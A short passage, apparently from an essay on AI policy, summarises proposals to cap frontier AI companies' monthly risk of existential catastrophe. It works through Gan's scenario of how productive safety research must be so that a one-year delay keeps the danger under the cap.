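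Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, offer several other options, which they call tentative. One would cap each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe at, for example, 1 percent per month, as estimated by outside assessors. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asked whether a government could keep a cap close to this while delaying AI by no more than a year, to avoid losing its lead to a rival.

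In Gan's scenario, the last stage of development would be 57 times too dangerous without further safety research. Halving the danger almost six times would fix this, and would take researchers about 17 months with all of a company's computers working on safety. Development would take 18 months at full speed, so a one-year delay allows 30 months. Keeping both promises therefore requires safety research to be at least 57 percent as productive as the scenario assumes, and in practice more, because the company also needs some of its computers to develop the models. The assumed productivity comes from the AI Futures Project's judgements, since nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes.
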